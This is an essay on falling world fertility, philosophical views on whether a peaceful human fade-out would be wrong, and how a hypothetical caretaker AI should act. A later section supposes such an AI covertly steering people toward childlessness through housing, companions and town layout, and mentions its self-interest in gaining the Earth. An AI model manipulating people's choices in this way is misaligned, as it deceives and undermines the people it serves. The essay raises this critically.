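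The world's population may peak sooner than the UN projects. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter about the UN, says that birth rates have been falling faster than the UN predicted and that budget cuts have delayed its next projection to 2027. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the global fertility rate probably fell below replacement in 2026. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they put the worldwide replacement level nearer 2.2 children per woman than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries, and that they expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3% below the UN's projections.

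Low fertility also seems to last. The yearly rate can mislead, because it drops when women postpone having children and recovers when they stop postponing, even if they have the same number overall. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looked at 55 countries and territories where the rate had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen below 1.5 again. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, instead counted the children women had over their lifetimes, and found no recovery where that number had become low.

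If women worldwide had 1.4 children on average, the present rate in the European Union, each generation would be about a third smaller than the one before, because 1.4 is two-thirds of the replacement rate of 2.1. The table starts with eight billion people and assumes 30 years between generations. In the last column, fertility returns to replacement after 150 years.

| Years from now | 1.4 births per woman throughout | 1.4 for 150 years, then 2.1 |
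|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 150 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 300 | 140 million | 1.1 billion |
| 600 | 2.4 million | 1.1 billion |
| 900 | 42,000 | 1.1 billion |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, because nobody has reason to think one rate would hold for 900 years. The world fertility rate was 5.3 in 1963, and anyone who assumed it would stay there would have predicted endless rapid growth. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, find that the population's eventual size depends on when fertility starts to rise towards replacement, if it ever does. In *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, describes scenarios for 2300 that range from about one billion people to more than 15 billion. The central scenario assumes that fertility settles at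 1.75 and gives 4.2 billion.

Groups that have large families might also reverse the decline. If 1% of people had three children per woman and all their descendants did the same, while everyone else had 1.4, the total population would stop falling after about 180 years, at around 1.4 billion. But children often don't copy their parents. If half of that group's children grew up to have small families, the group would shrink. In *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues likewise conclude that a recovery is not guaranteed even if children of large families tend to have large families themselves.

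Good care might make a shrinking population less likely to recover. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) considers whether such a population would become poorer, so that careers and travel competed less with having children and births rose again. AI could prevent this by keeping life comfortable. The argument is speculative, and Dougan admits there is no evidence that poverty would have this effect. A small population is also easier to wipe out, as Spears and Geruso (2023) warn in *With a Whimper*, so a long decline could end in extinction well before people chose to stop having children. A caretaker AI could protect a small population from many such threats, provided the AI itself did not fail.

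### What would be wrong if nobody were killed?

Billions of people will die in the coming century whether or not humanity survives it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the key difference seems to be whether others outlive them. Nobody has to die early in a fade-out, so we can ask whether that difference matters without also asking about killing.

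People seem to care more about the difference between near-extinction and extinction when nobody's death distracts from it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) reports a study in which people compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, and one that killed everyone. They tended to see the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction as worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, more of them thought the second step was worse. Philosophers disagree about whether these intuitions are right.

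If the world is better the more happy lives it contains, a fade-out would be an enormous loss. At 94 million births a year, 94 trillion more people would be born over the next million years. Clifton sets out two common objections to this view in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* The first is that a reason to make people happy is not obviously a reason to create more happy people. The second is that a vast, grim society could contain more total happiness than a small, wonderful one, although losing the wonderful one seems much sadder. The view can also favour fade-out, as in Derek Shiller's argument, if other beings would get more happiness from our resources.

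In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) argues that, from a standpoint outside anyone's particular life, it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. People still have good personal reasons to want successors, because they hope somebody will remember them and value their work. On this view, a last generation without such hopes would have no reason to regret being the last.

But when humanity dies out seems to matter, because of what people would leave unfinished. If humanity had died out in 1700, it would never have abolished slavery or eradicated smallpox. Lenman could rightly answer that nobody would have been left to suffer from either, but a history that ends with slavery still in place seems worse than one in which people abolished it. We may be living with wrongs just as serious. The objection supports surviving long enough to put them right, though perhaps not forever.

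In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilization would disappear, existing people would suffer pain or die, and existing people would suffer psychologically. She accepts only the last two, because they concern people who exist and can object to how others treat them. A fade-out that an AI forced on people who wanted children would therefore be wrong, because it would cause them great distress, but one that everybody chose calmly might wrong nobody.

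Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that people who never exist have no claim to be born. If everyone alive gladly took a pill that made them slightly happier and permanently infertile, no existing person would have a complaint, but a slightly better mood hardly seems a good enough reason to end humanity. Finneron-Burns could reply that a choice may be foolish or sad without wronging anyone. Many people will still feel that this reply leaves out the main thing lost.

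In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick tries to explain that loss without giving rights to people who never exist. He argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a language or an animal species may be, and that the right response to something valuable in this way is to keep it going. This gives us a reason to have successors, but not to have as many as possible, since ten million people would carry on humanity just as eight billion would.

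Fanciullo objects in *Why prevent human extinction?* that valuing humanity for its own sake can conflict with the welfare of future people. Suppose humanity could survive only in a few crowded shelters, where most people would find life barely worth living or worse. On Frick's view, humanity's value would still be a reason to have children there, even though most of them would have such poor lives. A defender of Frick can reply that the children's welfare would outweigh the value of survival, or that humanity is valuable only when people live decently. Both replies are reasonable, and the conflict need not arise under good care, because the children would have good lives. Frick's argument therefore has more force in a comfortable fade-out than in most other kinds of extinction.

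In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler considers how a fade-out would affect the people living through it. He imagines that humanity inexplicably becomes unable to reproduce, as in P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, which Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now* also recalls. Everyone alive could still live a full life, but a young researcher would have little reason to begin work on a cancer treatment that needed 60 years. Scheffler thinks that many other activities, including some that seem to be about the present, would also lose their point, because people had been relying on strangers not yet born without realizing it.

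If this reliance were complete, any last generation would live empty lives. That would make the lives before theirs less worthwhile, and so on back to us, much as Samuelson's workers would stop supporting the old if they knew which generation was the last. Since humanity will presumably end one day, the worth of every life would already be in doubt. Scheffler's claim has to be more modest, because friendship, music and a good meal don't need anyone to come later. So a last generation could arrange its life around such things, and a caretaker AI could finish the mathematics and look after the libraries. Whether that would be enough depends on the person, since a retired couple might hardly notice the change but a teacher would eventually have no one to teach.

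### What a caretaker should do

None of these views would justify forcing anyone to have a child. Even Frick's view gives only one reason among others, and forcing women through pregnancy would be worse than most of the wrongs a caretaker might hope to prevent. A caretaker AI should therefore respect people's decisions, but it can do a lot to help people who want children and can't have them.

The 2026 UN survey covered more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Mascarenhas reports in *Young people want families, children. UN report flags what's stopping them* that 72% named financial insecurity as a factor in not having children. A quarter of those aged 35 to 39 had fewer children than they wanted by that age. allAfrica lists a lack of stable jobs and housing among the other main obstacles. The survey reached only people with internet access, and saying you want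 a child takes less commitment than having one. Still, an AI that could give every couple a home, a secure income and reliable childcare would remove many of the obstacles they report.

Births might still stay below replacement. If the 9% who want no children had none, everyone else would need to average 2.3 children to reach replacement. If they had two each, the overall rate would be 1.8. Singapore committed almost S$7 billion to supporting marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget year, after its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. Geruso and Spears find that such policies can change when women have children without much affecting how many they have. A caretaker AI could offer far more than any government has, so we can't tell from past results what it could achieve. But it would also make life without children easier, for example by looking after people in old age.

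Money would not help people who can't find a partner. Heute reports that among people aged 25 to 39 who want a relationship, about one in five women and nearly one in three men are single. [Re]Group favours the explanation that people are moving their lives online, though demographers disagree about the cause. A caretaker AI that gave everyone a charming artificial companion might leave more people single. It could instead help people meet, and let single people raise children with plenty of support.

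Helping people with their own choices about children is different from setting a target for births. InDepthNews' *UNFPA Attributes Decreasing Birth Rates to Living Costs, Sexist Norms, and Future Fears* (2025) reports the UN Population Fund's warning that baby bonuses and fertility targets are largely ineffective and can violate people's rights. In an earlier survey by the Fund, one person in five had felt pressure to have children when they didn't want to. An AI that aimed to raise the birth rate could apply such pressure very skilfully, so an AI should help a woman who wants an abortion as readily as one who wants fertility treatment.

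If people had this help and births still stayed low, the AI would have time to wait. At 1.4 births per woman, a population of eight billion would take about 500 years to shrink to ten million. Each generation could see the trend and decide whether to have larger families, and the AI would owe them honest figures. If nearly everyone stopped having children at once, people would have only a few decades to change their minds before the youngest women became too old to have children. In that case, the AI could keep frozen eggs and sperm from willing donors, which would cost very little, and no one would have to use them.

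It would be much more controversial for the AI to use the donated cells itself. Suppose the last thousand people were old and childless, and the AI could raise a new generation from those cells. Frick's argument gives it a reason to do so, while Lenman and Finneron-Burns would see no need. The old people's choice not to have children would not by itself entitle them to veto the plan, because their freedom to refuse parenthood covers only their own bodies and families. The children's interests matter more. They might have good lives, but they would grow up with hardly any human adults, and an AI would have created them partly to preserve a species. It would be kinder to begin earlier, while there were still many people willing to adopt.

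### Whether people could really agree to it

Suppose a caretaker AI never forbade anyone to have children, but it built excellent one-bedroom flats and very few family homes, designed companions more attentive than any human partner, and put every playground at the edge of town. Births fell to 0.9 per woman, and everyone could truthfully say they had chosen their family size. It would be hard to call those choices free if the AI had arranged the town to lower the birth rate.

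Any caretaker would influence births, because decisions about housing, schools and working hours all affect them, and no town could serve as a neutral standard. But people could compare arrangements by having the AI build family homes and nurseries in 50 towns chosen at random, leaving 50 others as they were, and counting births over 20 years. If women in the first group had 1.9 children and women in the second had 1.2, the way the AI had built the towns would explain much of the low rate, and people could then decide which arrangement they wanted. If both groups had the same low rate, a preference for small families would be a more believable explanation, although both might still share attitudes that the AI had taught them at school.

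The caretaker's own interests also matter. A nephew who helps his elderly aunt write a will that leaves him everything may have done nothing improper, but a court would want to look closely at how the will was made. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would gain the rest of the universe. An AI that stood to gain the Earth if humanity faded out should not be people's only source of advice about having children. Its advice would be easier to trust if there were an agreement that the Earth's land would pass to a nature reserve.

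People can also agree to their own part in a fade-out without agreeing to the whole. A couple who stop at one child make almost no difference to the size of humanity, and they may hope that others will have more. If four billion couples did the same, humanity would shrink by half in a generation, even if none of them wanted it to. Dougan compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act sensibly use up something they all want to keep. People could vote on what they want for humanity as a whole. The result could justify spending more on families, but a majority that preferred a fade-out could not use it to stop anyone else from having children.

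A fade-out that respected everybody's choices would need almost everyone in every generation to choose not to have children. If only one person in a thousand wanted a family, that would still be eight million of today's eight billion people. If they had enough children to replace themselves, and their descendants did the same, humanity would continue and the caretaker's work would have no end date.
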